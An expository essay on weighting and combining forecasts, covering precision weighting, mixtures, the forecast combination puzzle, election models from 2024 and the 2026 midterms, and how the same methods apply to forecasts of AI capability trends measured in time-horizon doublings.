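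The choice of method barely affects who is favored. If we assume bell curves, Trump's chance of winning Pennsylvania is 63 percent with the blend and 62 percent with the mixture. The choice matters more for lopsided results. His chance of winning by over 20 points is about 1 percent with the blend and 5 percent with the mixture.

538 admitted that an academic Bayesian would not build the model this way, since the uncertainty no longer shrinks when a second source confirms the first. But the method let 538 give a weight for any state on any day, and it greatly reduced the risk of repeating what happened in Wisconsin.

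There is a statistical case for mixtures as well. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, start from a weakness of standard Bayesian averaging, which gives each model a weight according to how probable it is that the model is the true one. That makes little sense if none of them is true. *Stacking* instead chooses the mixture that best predicts cases left out when fitting the models. With a logarithmic score, it picks the weights that maximize

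Σ log(w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ)),

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability density that model k gave to outcome i without having seen it. A model can earn weight by covering cases that the other misses, even if it is worse on average. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out a limitation. If the real process adds the two influences together, no mixture of the two forecasts can reproduce it, because each simulation comes from only one of them.

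### How far could the polls still move?

Three days before Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, 538 gave him a 53 percent chance of winning. The *Economist*'s model gave him about 25 percent. Nate Silver, who had built 538's earlier models, gave him 28 percent in his rival forecast, the Silver Bulletin. The polling averages at 538 and the *Economist* were nearly the same. Among voters who chose one of the two parties, Trump had 51.6 percent in 538's average and 51.3 percent in the *Economist*'s.

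Silver, in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model* (2024), set out his own calculation. His polls had Biden losing the popular vote by 2 points, his fundamentals had him winning by 2.5, and his model put roughly 70 percent on the polls:

0.7 × (−2.0) + 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.65.

538's national figures were Trump +1.9 in the polls, Biden +3.3 in the fundamentals and Biden +2.6 in the final forecast, which implies weights of about 15 percent on the polls and 85 percent on the fundamentals. Most of the gap between 538's forecast and Silver's came from these weights. Applying Silver's 70/30 split to 538's inputs gives Trump +0.3, close to Silver's own result.

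Silver objected that 538 was putting most of the weight on the source it considered less reliable. The interval 538 published for the fundamentals ran from about Trump +20 to Biden +30, wider than the one for the polls. Under precision weighting, an 85 percent weight on the fundamentals would require the polls' standard deviation to be 2.4 times the fundamentals'. Silver was right, and in August 538 conceded that its model had overemphasized the fundamentals.

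That still leaves open what the correct weight was. Gelman, who had helped build both 538's and the *Economist*'s models, drew a useful distinction in *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024) between the polls today (A), the polls just before the election (B) and the result (C). Treating today's polling average as a forecast assumes that all three are equal. Silver makes the same distinction and calls the gap between A and B "drift" and the gap between B and C "error."

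Gelman's *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) identifies drift as the main disagreement between the forecasters. 538 allowed for swings like the one in 1988, when Michael Dukakis lost a large lead. Silver and the *Economist* assumed that a polarized electorate would move much less. Gelman asks readers to imagine Dukakis at 52 percent of the two-party vote, and doubts that anyone should have given him a 75 percent chance. He does not say which assumption was right for 2024. He also objects to describing weights as if modelers set them directly, because in a Bayesian model they follow from the assumed sizes of drift and error.

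538's published averages show how much the drift assumption matters. In a typical state, the polling margin moved by an average of 12 points between the start of the campaign and Election Day, 6 points from 75 days out, and 3 points from mid-October. The final polls missed the result by an average of 3.8 points. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 1.25 times the average miss. The table combines drift and final error and compares the total with fundamentals with a standard deviation of 9 points, the figure 538 used in August.

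| Average drift still to come | Total standard deviation of polls | Precision weight on polls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 15.7 | 25% |
| 6 points | 8.9 | 51% |
| 3 points | 6.1 | 69% |
| None | 4.8 | 78% |

Halving the expected drift from 6 points to 3 raises the weight from about 50 percent to about Silver's 70 percent. So a forecaster could reasonably have chosen either weight in the summer of 2024, depending on whether they thought the elections of the 1970s and 1980s were still relevant. Silver had two good reasons to think 538's drift figures were too high. They included polls going back to 1948, and they came from state averages, where monthly changes are often sampling noise. But 538 counts only the elections after 1996 as polarized, and the six before 2024, though calm, are too few to rule out a large drift in a later campaign.

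On the figures in the last row of the table, precision weighting would leave about a fifth of the weight on the fundamentals on Election Day, because it counts the final polling error. 538's August model put 98.5 percent on the polls by then. 538 said that it left the final polling error out of the weights and simulated it separately. Silver's model relies on the polls even more. Outside the Beltway's *Harris Leads But Could Still Lose* quotes him saying that the fundamentals have no influence by Election Day. Both choices are hard to reconcile with 538's finding that the fundamentals had tended to miss in the opposite direction from the polls, which would make them more useful on Election Day, although 538 itself called that pattern a coincidence.

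Silver's election model uses nine factors, rather than one historical figure, to estimate drift. *How the election model handles a candidate swap* (Silver, 2024) lists them, including the number of undecided voters, political polarization and the gap between the polls and the fundamentals. When Harris replaced Biden, four of the nine pointed to more uncertainty and two to less. The model also counts time around major events as longer than it is, so the day of a debate counts as a week.

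Polls can also drift in a particular direction. In *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024), Gelman doubted that polls wander at random and noted that they were already about where the fundamentals would put them. If polls usually move toward the fundamentals, a forecaster should expect a gap between them to close. The pull in 538's July model was based on this idea, but its strength was wrong. The fundamentals need updating as well. Gelman and his colleagues reduced the role of the economy in the *Economist*'s 2024 model because polarized voters respond to it less, as he explains in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024).

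The result in November couldn't settle the argument because the race forecast in July never took place. Gelman also noticed that a forecast's caution seemed to depend more on the site than on the modeler. In August 2020, when Silver ran 538's model, its interval for Florida was 32 points wide, compared with 22 for the *Economist*'s. 538's 2024 interval for Pennsylvania, which Silver criticized, was 35 points wide.

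### Three sources in 2026

G. Elliott Morris, who designed 538's 2024 model, later built FiftyPlusOne's model for the 2026 midterms. The newer model combines polls, fundamentals and race ratings, and weights each source by how accurately it predicted elections the model had not been fitted to. With three sources, as with two, each weight is the source's precision divided by the sum of all the precisions.

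By Election Day, a typical House forecast is about 50 percent polls, 40 percent fundamentals and 10 percent ratings. If these weights came from precision alone, the standard deviation of the ratings' errors would be about 2.2 times that of the polls' (the square root of 50/10). Senate forecasts rely more on polls late in the campaign than House forecasts do, because pollsters survey Senate races more often. Four months before Election Day, fundamentals have the most weight in both chambers, with polls second in the House.

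The percentages are averages, and each race gets its own weights. A forecast for a seat with a dozen recent polls relies heavily on them, while one for a seat with none relies more on fundamentals and ratings. FiftyPlusOne then adjusts some weights by hand. It gives fundamentals and ratings less weight in Senate races without an incumbent. When the polls in a well-polled race differ sharply from the fundamentals, it gives the polls slightly more weight, which would have helped forecast Democratic wins in Republican states in 2012.

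FiftyPlusOne centers its forecast on the weighted average and sets the spread from the model's own errors in past campaigns, rather than from the precision formula or a mixture. For each type of error, the standard deviation has a base level on election eve plus an amount that grows with the square root of the days left. Independent daily changes would produce this square-root growth because their variances add. If the growing part is 3 points at 25 days, it is 6 points at 100 days. The spread is also larger where polls are scarce or the three sources disagree, so the forecast keeps the most useful property of a mixture.

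The record behind this has about 100,000 errors, one for each seat and week since 2006, but they come from only about ten elections. FiftyPlusOne therefore allows for unusually large national errors. Other modelers estimate the weights by regression. In *A Dynamic Forecast*, Lindsay and Allen (2024) predicted each state's result from its previous vote and from polls taken at the same point in earlier campaigns, and the weight on the polls rose as the election approached. With so few elections, any weights estimated from the record are uncertain.

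### From points to doublings

A forecaster can use precision weighting for AI after converting quantities that grow exponentially into logarithms. Suppose extrapolating a trend gives a time horizon of 64 hours at the end of next year, and an expert panel expects 16. In base-2 logarithms, where each unit is one doubling, these are 6 and 4. Equal weights give 5, or 32 hours, which is one doubling from each forecast. Averaging the hours directly would give 40, which is closer to the trend only because the trend's figure is larger. Fithian's warning about unequal doublings matters less at these time horizons, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human completion time for tasks that take more than 30 minutes.

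The two methods give quite different forecasts when the sources are far apart. Suppose each source has a standard deviation of 1 doubling. For the 64-hour and 16-hour forecasts, the blend has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings and the mixture 1.4. At a later target date, the trend might give 1,024 hours while the panel still says 16. The blend is then centered on 128 hours, still with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. But 128 hours is three of the sources' standard deviations from each forecast, so the blend puts most of its probability around a value that is almost impossible under either source. The mixture has a standard deviation of 3.2 doublings and puts half its probability near each forecast.

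This suggests using precision weighting to forecast next year's time horizon or benchmark score, where both sources are noisy estimates of the same thing and usually come out fairly close. A mixture is better when the sources assume different futures, for example when the trend assumes that chip supplies keep growing and the experts expect a shortage. But a mixture has the weakness that Yoo described. If a shortage slows progress without stopping it, the result could fall between the two forecasts, where the mixture puts very little probability. The forecaster can fix that by adding a third scenario for a partial slowdown.

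### How a trend's error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error of a trend forecast and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the constant, which is the slope of the trend, from the last m yearly changes. After τ years, the variance of the error is

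K² × (τ + τ²/m).

If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, the whole expression is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

The τ in the brackets represents accumulated shocks, which work like drift in the polls. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. That error repeats every year, so its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to τ, while the typical effect of the shocks grows only with the square root of τ. The two terms are equal when τ = m, when the forecast looks ahead as many years as the data cover. With five years of data, slope error accounts for a sixth of the variance one year ahead and four-fifths twenty years ahead.

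Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from five years of changes. Once they allowed for shocks in neighboring years to resemble each other, the errors grew about as the formula implies. They also found larger shocks in technologies that improve faster. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its yearly shock was about as large as its yearly improvement. Measured progress in AI is faster still, which is a reason for caution in forecasting it.

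METR estimates that the AI time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. That is 2.8 doublings a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Uncertainty about the slope therefore adds 0.29 doublings to the error after one year and 1.45 after five years, which is a factor of 2.7 in the time horizon.

The choice of starting year matters much more. METR's doubling time is 196 days (1.9 doublings a year) for data from 2019 on, and 89 days (4.1 doublings a year) for data from 2024 on. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 5 after one year and more than 2,000 after five. The election forecasters faced the same problem when they had to choose between drift since 1948 and drift in recent campaigns. A confidence interval for a single fit doesn't include the uncertainty about the starting year. *The Customer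 Is the Builder* (2026) projects when AI will reach a time horizon of a working month or year, with bands that come from refitting the trend 10,000 times on random selections of models. According to the paper, these bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

The starting level is also uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, from 170 to 729 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Errors in the level don't grow as the forecast looks further ahead, but they can affect the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less, which makes the trend slightly flatter.

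For a milestone without a set date, these errors shift the forecast of when it will be reached. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to 2,000, about a working year, takes 5.6 doublings. That would take 2 years at METR's middle rate, 3 at the slow one and 1.4 at the fast one. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, about four months at the middle rate.

Training compute has a much steadier trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for the compute of leading models, with an interval from 5.1 to 5.5. For the 80 percent time horizon, it gives 6.8 months, with an interval from 6.0 to 7.8. In doublings per year, the slope for compute is nearly three times as precise. Compute still shouldn't get nine times the weight in a capability forecast, because translating compute into capability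 adds uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 54 percent of the growth in time horizons to compute and the rest to better algorithms, with a range for the compute share of 29 to 69 percent. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would double about 2.4 times a year with a 29 percent share and about 1.8 times with a 69 percent share. After five years, those two forecasts would differ by a factor of about 7.

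### When experts should gain weight

In election models, polls gain weight as the vote approaches because their error shrinks while the fundamentals' error stays about the same. By the same logic, an AI forecast could rely on the compute trend for next year and on experts for 2040, but only if the experts' error grows more slowly than the trend's as the forecast looks further ahead.

The table compares two assumptions about how expert error grows. The trend's error combines a level error of 0.54 doublings and a slope error of 0.29 doublings a year, both from METR's intervals, with yearly shocks of 0.5 doublings. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies shocks of about that size if the slope is measured this precisely from three years of data. This estimate is generous because it ignores the choice of starting year. The expert errors are invented. In the "slow" columns, they start at 1.5 doublings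 and grow by 0.1 doublings a year. In the "same rate" columns, they are always 1.5 times the trend's error.

| Years ahead | Trend error | Expert error (slow) | Weight on trend | Expert error (same rate) | Weight on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 78% | 1.2 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 62% | 2.0 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% | 2.9 | 69% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 34% | 5.0 | 69% |

If the experts' error grows slowly, their forecast gets more weight than the trend beyond about five years. If both errors grow at the same rate, the weights stay the same, even though both forecasts become much less accurate.

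One reason to expect slower growth is that experts can reject absurd results. At 2.8 doublings a year, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 5 million working years within a decade, and a task of that length is hard to imagine. An expert who knows how many chips factories can make, or how much electricity is available, can forecast a much shorter horizon.

The evidence on experts' accuracy is less encouraging. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted AI scores on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent. Both groups expected slower progress, so caution about trends didn't protect them from large errors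 over a few years. Farmer and Lafond also mention that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low for decades, by a factor of about three, or 1.6 doublings. If experts base their views on METR's chart, their errors will grow along with the trend's.

Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and experts side by side, but they note that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess. In the table, the trend gets more weight than the experts for a forecast one year ahead under either assumption. At ten years, the trend's weight is 34 percent under one assumption and 69 percent under the other. Nobody has the record of ten-year AI forecasts needed to choose between them, so a forecaster who publishes a blend for 2036 should give the result for both weights.

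## Why a simple average is hard to beat

Precision weighting requires each source's standard deviation, which a forecaster can only estimate from past errors, and there are few of them. About 20 presidential elections have usable polls, and each adds only one national error per source, however many states and weeks the modeler counts. AI forecasters have even less data. METR's time horizons go back to 2019 and have doubled faster since 2024 than before, which makes perhaps two or three distinct periods of progress. With so few past errors, giving every source the same weight often works better than estimating the weights.

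### The forecast combination puzzle

Calculated weights often do worse than a simple average, which in theory should never happen because equal weights are always one of the options. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson tried a range of weighting schemes in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that combined forecasts did well against single models, but that the best schemes often adjusted little or not at all to past data. They named this the *forecast combination puzzle*.

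Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the simple average's strong performance to estimation error. The formula for the best weights assumes that the forecaster knows how large each source's errors usually are. With a short record, the forecaster has only rough estimates, and the resulting mistakes in the weights can reduce accuracy more than good weights would improve it. Smith and Wallis found support for this in simulated data and in a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies.

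*The Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Claeskens and colleagues, 2014) explains why a blend with estimated weights is not guaranteed to beat a simple average. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary by chance and may be correlated with the forecasts they multiply. The blend can then be biased even if every source is unbiased, and its variance is larger than the usual formula implies.

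*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports a 2011 analysis by Graham Elliott which found that even the best weights often improve on a simple average by too little to offset the error in estimating them. When all the sources have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated, the gain is zero, because the simple average is already the best blend. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the process behind the data may change, so that weights fitted to old errors no longer suit it.

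### A worked example

Suppose that the polls have a true standard deviation of 4 points and the fundamentals one of 5, with independent errors. The best weight on the polls is 25/41, or 61 percent. Any other weight w raises the variance of the blend's error by

41 × (w − 0.61)².

Equal weights add about 0.5 to the variance, compared with the best weights. A forecaster who instead estimates the weight from n past elections gets a standard error of roughly 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 / √n, or 0.48/√n, which adds about 9.3/n to the variance on average.

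| Weights | Average variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 9.76 | 3.12 |
| Equal | 10.25 | 3.20 |
| Estimated from 10 elections | 10.68 | 3.27 |
| Estimated from 20 elections | 10.22 | 3.20 |
| Estimated from 40 elections | 9.99 | 3.16 |

Estimated weights need data from about 19 elections to do as well as equal weights, and that is nearly the whole record of presidential polling. Even knowing the true errors exactly would improve the forecast by only 0.08 points.

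A difference that small is almost impossible to detect, so the election record is unlikely to show whether putting 60 percent of the weight on the polls is better than 50. If the errors follow bell curves, it would take about 320 presidential elections, or nearly 1,300 years, for the advantage of the best weights over equal weights to reach two standard errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a general version of this result. When two blends use the same sources with different weights, the variability of the sources can easily hide the effect of the weights, which makes it hard to tell the blends apart with standard tests.

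Correlated errors make estimation harder still. If c is the covariance of the two errors (their correlation times both standard deviations), the best weight on the polls becomes

w = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

In the example, a correlation of 0.7 gives the polls 85 percent of the weight. A correlation of 0.9 gives them 140 percent and the fundamentals minus 40 percent. If the true correlation is 0.8, ten elections could easily produce either estimate. Smith and Wallis's results support the common advice to leave covariances out when estimating weights, even though the formula includes them.

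The case for equal weights extends to mixtures. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for a broad family of scoring rules, if the sources are equally accurate on average, the best weights maximize the expected disagreement within the mixture. With two sources, the best weights are half each. The disagreement term in the variance of a mixture, w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)², also peaks at w = 0.5. The paper calls equal accuracy a plausible default when the forecaster is unsure which source is better.

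### When equal weights are a bad idea

Equal weights work badly when one source is much worse than the other. If the polls have a standard deviation of 4 points and the other source has one of 8, a simple average has a standard deviation of 4.5, so the forecaster would do better to use the polls alone. An average with weights estimated from only ten elections would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. For two independent sources, a simple average is less accurate than the better source once the weaker one's standard deviation is more than about 1.7 times as large.

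In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared teams of AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the team of the top ten programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while the team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind. A forecaster should decide which sources are good enough to include before averaging them.

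A forecaster can also move only part of the way from equal weights to estimated ones. In the example with standard deviations of 4 and 5, the best fraction to move is about n/(n + 19), where n is the number of elections. With ten elections that is about a third, so an estimated weight of 61 percent becomes 54 percent. The average variance falls to 10.08, lower than with either equal or fully estimated weights. FiftyPlusOne uses a formula of the same form for pollsters, keeping n/(n + 5) of the partisan lean it measures for a firm with n polls.

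For an AI blend with three periods to learn from, n/(n + 19) is 14 percent, so the forecaster should stay close to equal weights. But the 19 depends on how unequal the sources really are. If their standard deviations are 4 and 8, it drops to about 1, and three periods justify moving most of the way from equal weights to the estimated weights. A difference between two sources over three periods is therefore a fairly good reason to abandon equal weights only if it is very large.

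### Overconfident fundamentals models

Estimated weights can also err in a predictable direction, because precision weighting gives too much weight to any source whose error the modeler has underestimated. The error of a fundamentals model is easy to underestimate. FiftyPlusOne cites a 2013 study in which Lauderdale and Linzer argued that these models' predictions are less stable and less certain than their regression coefficients suggest. A factor that mattered a lot in one year can matter less in the next.

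A simple average is hard to beat partly because an equation fits past elections better than it predicts new ones. Suppose a fundamentals equation with six coefficients is fitted to 20 elections, and the unpredictable part of each result has a standard deviation of 3 points. Its typical error on those 20 elections will be about 3 × √(14/20) = 2.5 points, because the coefficients partly fit the noise. Its typical error on the next election will be about 3 × √(26/20) = 3.4 points. If the polls' error also has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the two sources deserve equal weights, but a modeler who uses the 2.5 will give the fundamentals 65 percent.

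Textbook formulas correct for the number of coefficients, but not for the equations the modeler tried and discarded, or for voters who respond to the economy differently than earlier generations did. FiftyPlusOne deals with changing voters by letting each coefficient drift from one election to the next, and it includes the extra uncertainty in the forecast.

FiftyPlusOne's main safeguard is to test its model only on elections that were not used to fit it. To evaluate a forecast for the 2018 midterms as of July 2018, it uses only the polls, ratings and fundraising reports available by that date and the results of earlier elections. It does this separately for the polling, fundamentals and ratings models and for the model that simulates their errors. The tests cover elections from 2012 to 2024. In the 2,129 forecasts FiftyPlusOne tallies, 1,959 of them for House races from 2016 on, the favorite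 lost 83 times. Candidates given a 75 percent chance won about 82 percent of the time, so the model was slightly underconfident.

The 83 losses are less impressive than they sound, because most congressional seats are safe and easy to predict. The tests also can't remove the influence of the modeler's memory of past elections. FiftyPlusOne gives extra weight to polls that disagree with the fundamentals, which helps with the 2012 Senate races. Since 2012 is one of the test years, that year's score is not entirely independent of the model's design.

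The other safeguard against extreme errors is to use a Student's t distribution, as FiftyPlusOne does, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. Fitting a bell curve to ten elections means assuming that the measured spread is the true one. FiftyPlusOne sets the t distribution's degrees of freedom, which control how fat the tails are, to the number of past elections, about ten. A bell curve gives a 0.3 percent chance of an error more than three times the distribution's scale. The t distribution gives 1.3 percent with ten degrees of freedom and 5.8 percent with three. An AI forecaster who counts three periods of progress could use three degrees of freedom, and would then expect a miss of that size about once in 17 forecasts, compared with once in 370 under a bell curve.

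### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Within two days, Morris, who built FiftyPlusOne's model, published a comparison of the final forecasts, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. It includes two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. The table gives the probabilities of Democratic control and the Brier scores from that comparison (Morris, 2026).

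| Source | House | Brier score | Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Four other forecasters, including the *Economist*, gave Democrats between 84 and 93 percent in the House. A simple average of all eight House probabilities is 92.6 percent, with a Brier score of 0.0055 (lower is better). That beats the average of the eight individual scores, 0.0072, but five of the eight sources scored better than the averaged forecast. When every source favors the eventual winner, the most confident one always beats the averaged forecast, and a reckless forecaster who said 100 percent would have beaten them all.

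The race raters did worse. In mid-September, the Cook Political Report had 206 House seats at least leaning Democratic, 208 at least leaning Republican and 21 toss-ups (Morris, 2026, *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats*). Splitting the toss-ups evenly would have left Democrats just short of the 218 seats needed for a majority. Morris argued at the time that Cook and two other raters were understating the party's chance of winning the House by about 30 percentage points. By October 30, Cook projected that Democrats would win 227 to 240 House seats and gain a net two to six in the Senate (Edwards, 2026, *Map shows 13 states where GOP dealt new blow in midterm election*). Democrats won about 255 to 260 House seats and gained at least eight in the Senate.

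Morris was grading his own model, which he placed second overall across six measures, behind the Silver Bulletin. The *New York Times* made an outside comparison of forecasts for individual races. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026), FiftyPlusOne's own account of that comparison, reports that its model was the most accurate over the whole campaign but that prediction markets did better in the final days. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026), a local television station's report from the morning after the vote, also found that markets largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. That is an easier test for markets, because their traders can read the polls.

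### An error that averaging could not remove

Polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, and the party was on track to win it by about 14. Across individual races and the national vote, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, while the typical miss in either direction since 1998 was 2.8 points (Morris 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). Polls missed Georgia's Senate race by almost 10 points. Morris mostly blames turnout models. He argues that pollsters reached a representative group of people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote, especially if they relied heavily on who had voted before.

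The forecasters all used much the same polls, so they shared the polls' error. Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* on election day that the forecasting team ElectIt had the Democrats 8.8 points ahead in the polls, close to the average at other major forecasters. Averaging any number of forecasts built on that figure would still have given a lead of about 9 points. FiftyPlusOne's median forecast was 53 Democratic Senate seats, and the party won at least 55, which was inside the model's interval (Morris, 2026, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*).

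A prediction game run by the election site Call the Map is a closer test of simple averaging. Players entered 54 ballots with predicted margins. *Prediction game results* shows that in the 71 competitive races scored so far, individual ballots missed by an average of 6.9 points and the site's model by 6.2. The average of all the players' predictions for each race missed by 5.7 points, and it was closer than the model in 54 of the 71 races.

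Those 54 wins are not separate pieces of evidence. Every ballot could start from the site's forecast, so the players' average was roughly that forecast plus whatever the players changed. In all 12 races where the two differed most, the players' average was more favorable to Democrats than the model's forecast. The players won most of the comparisons because they shared that one opinion in a year when Democrats beat expectations almost everywhere, and they would have lost them in a Republican year.

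### What one election can show

If you thought before the election that the 98 percent forecast for the House and the lowest one, 84 percent from Decision Desk HQ, were equally likely to come from the better model, the Democratic win would raise the first model's chance of being the better one only from 50 percent to 54 percent, or 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.84). The House result is therefore very weak evidence about which model is better. Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of control beat Kalshi's in both chambers on each of the last 95 days. Those 190 wins depend on only two outcomes, because FiftyPlusOne gave the eventual winner of each chamber a higher chance than Kalshi did throughout.

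In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King tell readers to judge their model on "the big picture, not any one election," and they check its calibration across many elections. A single election can still show that a model's probabilities are far too extreme, because a result that had almost no probability under the model is strong evidence against it. The 2026 polling miss was the fourth largest since 1998, which is within the normal range for a fat-tailed distribution of errors, so it wasn't a failure of that kind.

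The midterm scores also can't show whether FiftyPlusOne chose good weights, because its model differs from the Silver Bulletin's in how it adjusts polls, which fundamentals it uses and how it simulates errors. To test the weights alone, a forecaster would have to blend the same sources twice, once with the chosen weights and once with equal ones.

### A fair test of an AI blend

Such a comparison would work well for AI forecasts if someone recorded each source's forecast and the weights in advance, since anyone can find good weights once the answer is known. On the morning of the midterms, Call the Map's *Every forecast, side by side* (2026) listed the current figures from eight models and two markets on one sheet. Without such a record, even prominent numbers can be reported inconsistently. Morris's posts after the election give FiftyPlusOne's House probability as 99 percent in one place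 and 98 in another. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys already provide dated expert forecasts. Someone has to save the trend forecasts as well, because METR's estimates for old models change when it revises its methods.

The rules for settling each question also have to be fixed in advance. A question about time horizons should specify the success rate and the version of METR's tasks. METR's two estimates for GPT-5, from the original tasks and the January 2026 suite, differ by 0.6 doublings. A forecaster free to choose between them afterward could count many misses as hits.

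Scores should then count by period of progress, because questions about the same period tend to go wrong together. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred questions are worth 3.3 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth only 3.3. Suppose that a trend forecast beats an expert panel by 0.05 in Brier score on 90 questions from a fast year, and loses by 0.08 on 10 questions from a slow year. Counting by question, the trend wins by 0.037. Counting by year, it loses by 0.015. The honest conclusion is that each source has won once.

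In Metaculus's results, the top AI programs trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by about 1 point in spring 2026. The gap averages about 10 points over the six seasons Wilson lists, but that average doesn't describe any of the last four well.

Calendar years are convenient test periods because nobody can redraw them after seeing the scores. If a blend's weights were no better than equal ones, it would beat the simple average five years in a row about 3 percent of the time. In a test that began in January 2027, the blend would therefore have to win every year through 2031 for the result to be reasonably convincing.

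## Known biases and how to correct them

Reweighting sources cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose ten forecasters each overestimate a party's margin by 4 points on average, and each makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. A single forecaster's mean squared error is 4² + 6² = 52. Averaging all ten cuts the random part from 36 to 3.6 but leaves the 16 from the shared bias, for a total of 19.6. With a hundred forecasters, the total is 16.4. Subtracting 4 points from the average of the original ten would reduce its mean squared error to 3.6.

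This correction requires knowing that the bias is 4. A forecaster can only estimate a bias from past errors, and the estimate is useful only if the bias continues. Election modelers have a correction for race ratings that meets these conditions fairly well.

### Race raters who move too slowly

FiftyPlusOne compared race ratings from the last five midterms with the results. In seats rated toss-ups 180 days before the election, the party out of power won by about 5 points on average. Seats that the Cook Political Report rated as leaning against that party at the same stage ended almost exactly tied.

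To correct for this, the model first scores each rating on a scale from +3 (safe Democratic) to 0 (toss-up) to −3 (safe Republican), and uses past races to convert the scores into expected margins. In toss-up and lean seats, it then shifts the margin toward the national polls by the amount that would have brought past ratings closer to the results. The shift is largest early in the campaign and falls to zero by Election Day, when the raters have usually caught up. For example, if the shift in a toss-up seat started at 5 points 180 days before the election and shrank in a straight line, it would be 2.5 points at 90 days and 1.25 at 45.

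Some of the lag is still there in September. Morris tallied what became of Cook's House ratings from 45 days before the midterms of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022:

| Cook's rating 45 days out | Seats | Won by the party out of power |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, president's party | 69 | 12% |
| Lean, president's party | 86 | 22% |
| Toss-up | 131 | 67% |
| Lean, party out of power | 37 | 95% |
| Likely, party out of power | 73 | 100% |

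The three main raters' September 2026 ratings implied 218 Democratic seats, the minimum for a majority, if a toss-up meant a 50 percent chance and "lean" meant 70 percent. Morris replaced those assumed chances with historical rates and got 228 seats and an 83 percent chance that Democrats would win the House. For Cook alone, the total rose from 217 to 224. About half of that increase came from raising the Democrats' chance in its 21 toss-ups from 50 to 67 percent, which added about 3.6 seats.

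Democrats won 255 to 260 seats, so the correction went in the right direction and closed about a quarter of the gap. Part of the remaining gap came from a real change after June, rather than from raters being slow to update. Charlie Cook, founder of the Cook Political Report, thought the midterms looked normal until mid-summer and then turned against Republicans in August and September (Cook (2026), in *The numbers may not be historic, but voters' negativity sure was*).

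Shifting the ratings toward the national polls could not remove an error that the polls shared. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), published on August 3, already included the corrected ratings. It predicted that Democrats would win the House vote by 7 points, plus or minus 5, and a median of 230 seats, with a range of 211 to 253. *Midterm Elections 2026* (Dickerson, 2026) put the party on track to win the vote by 13 to 14 points. The vote margin and the seat count both fell outside the forecast's ranges.

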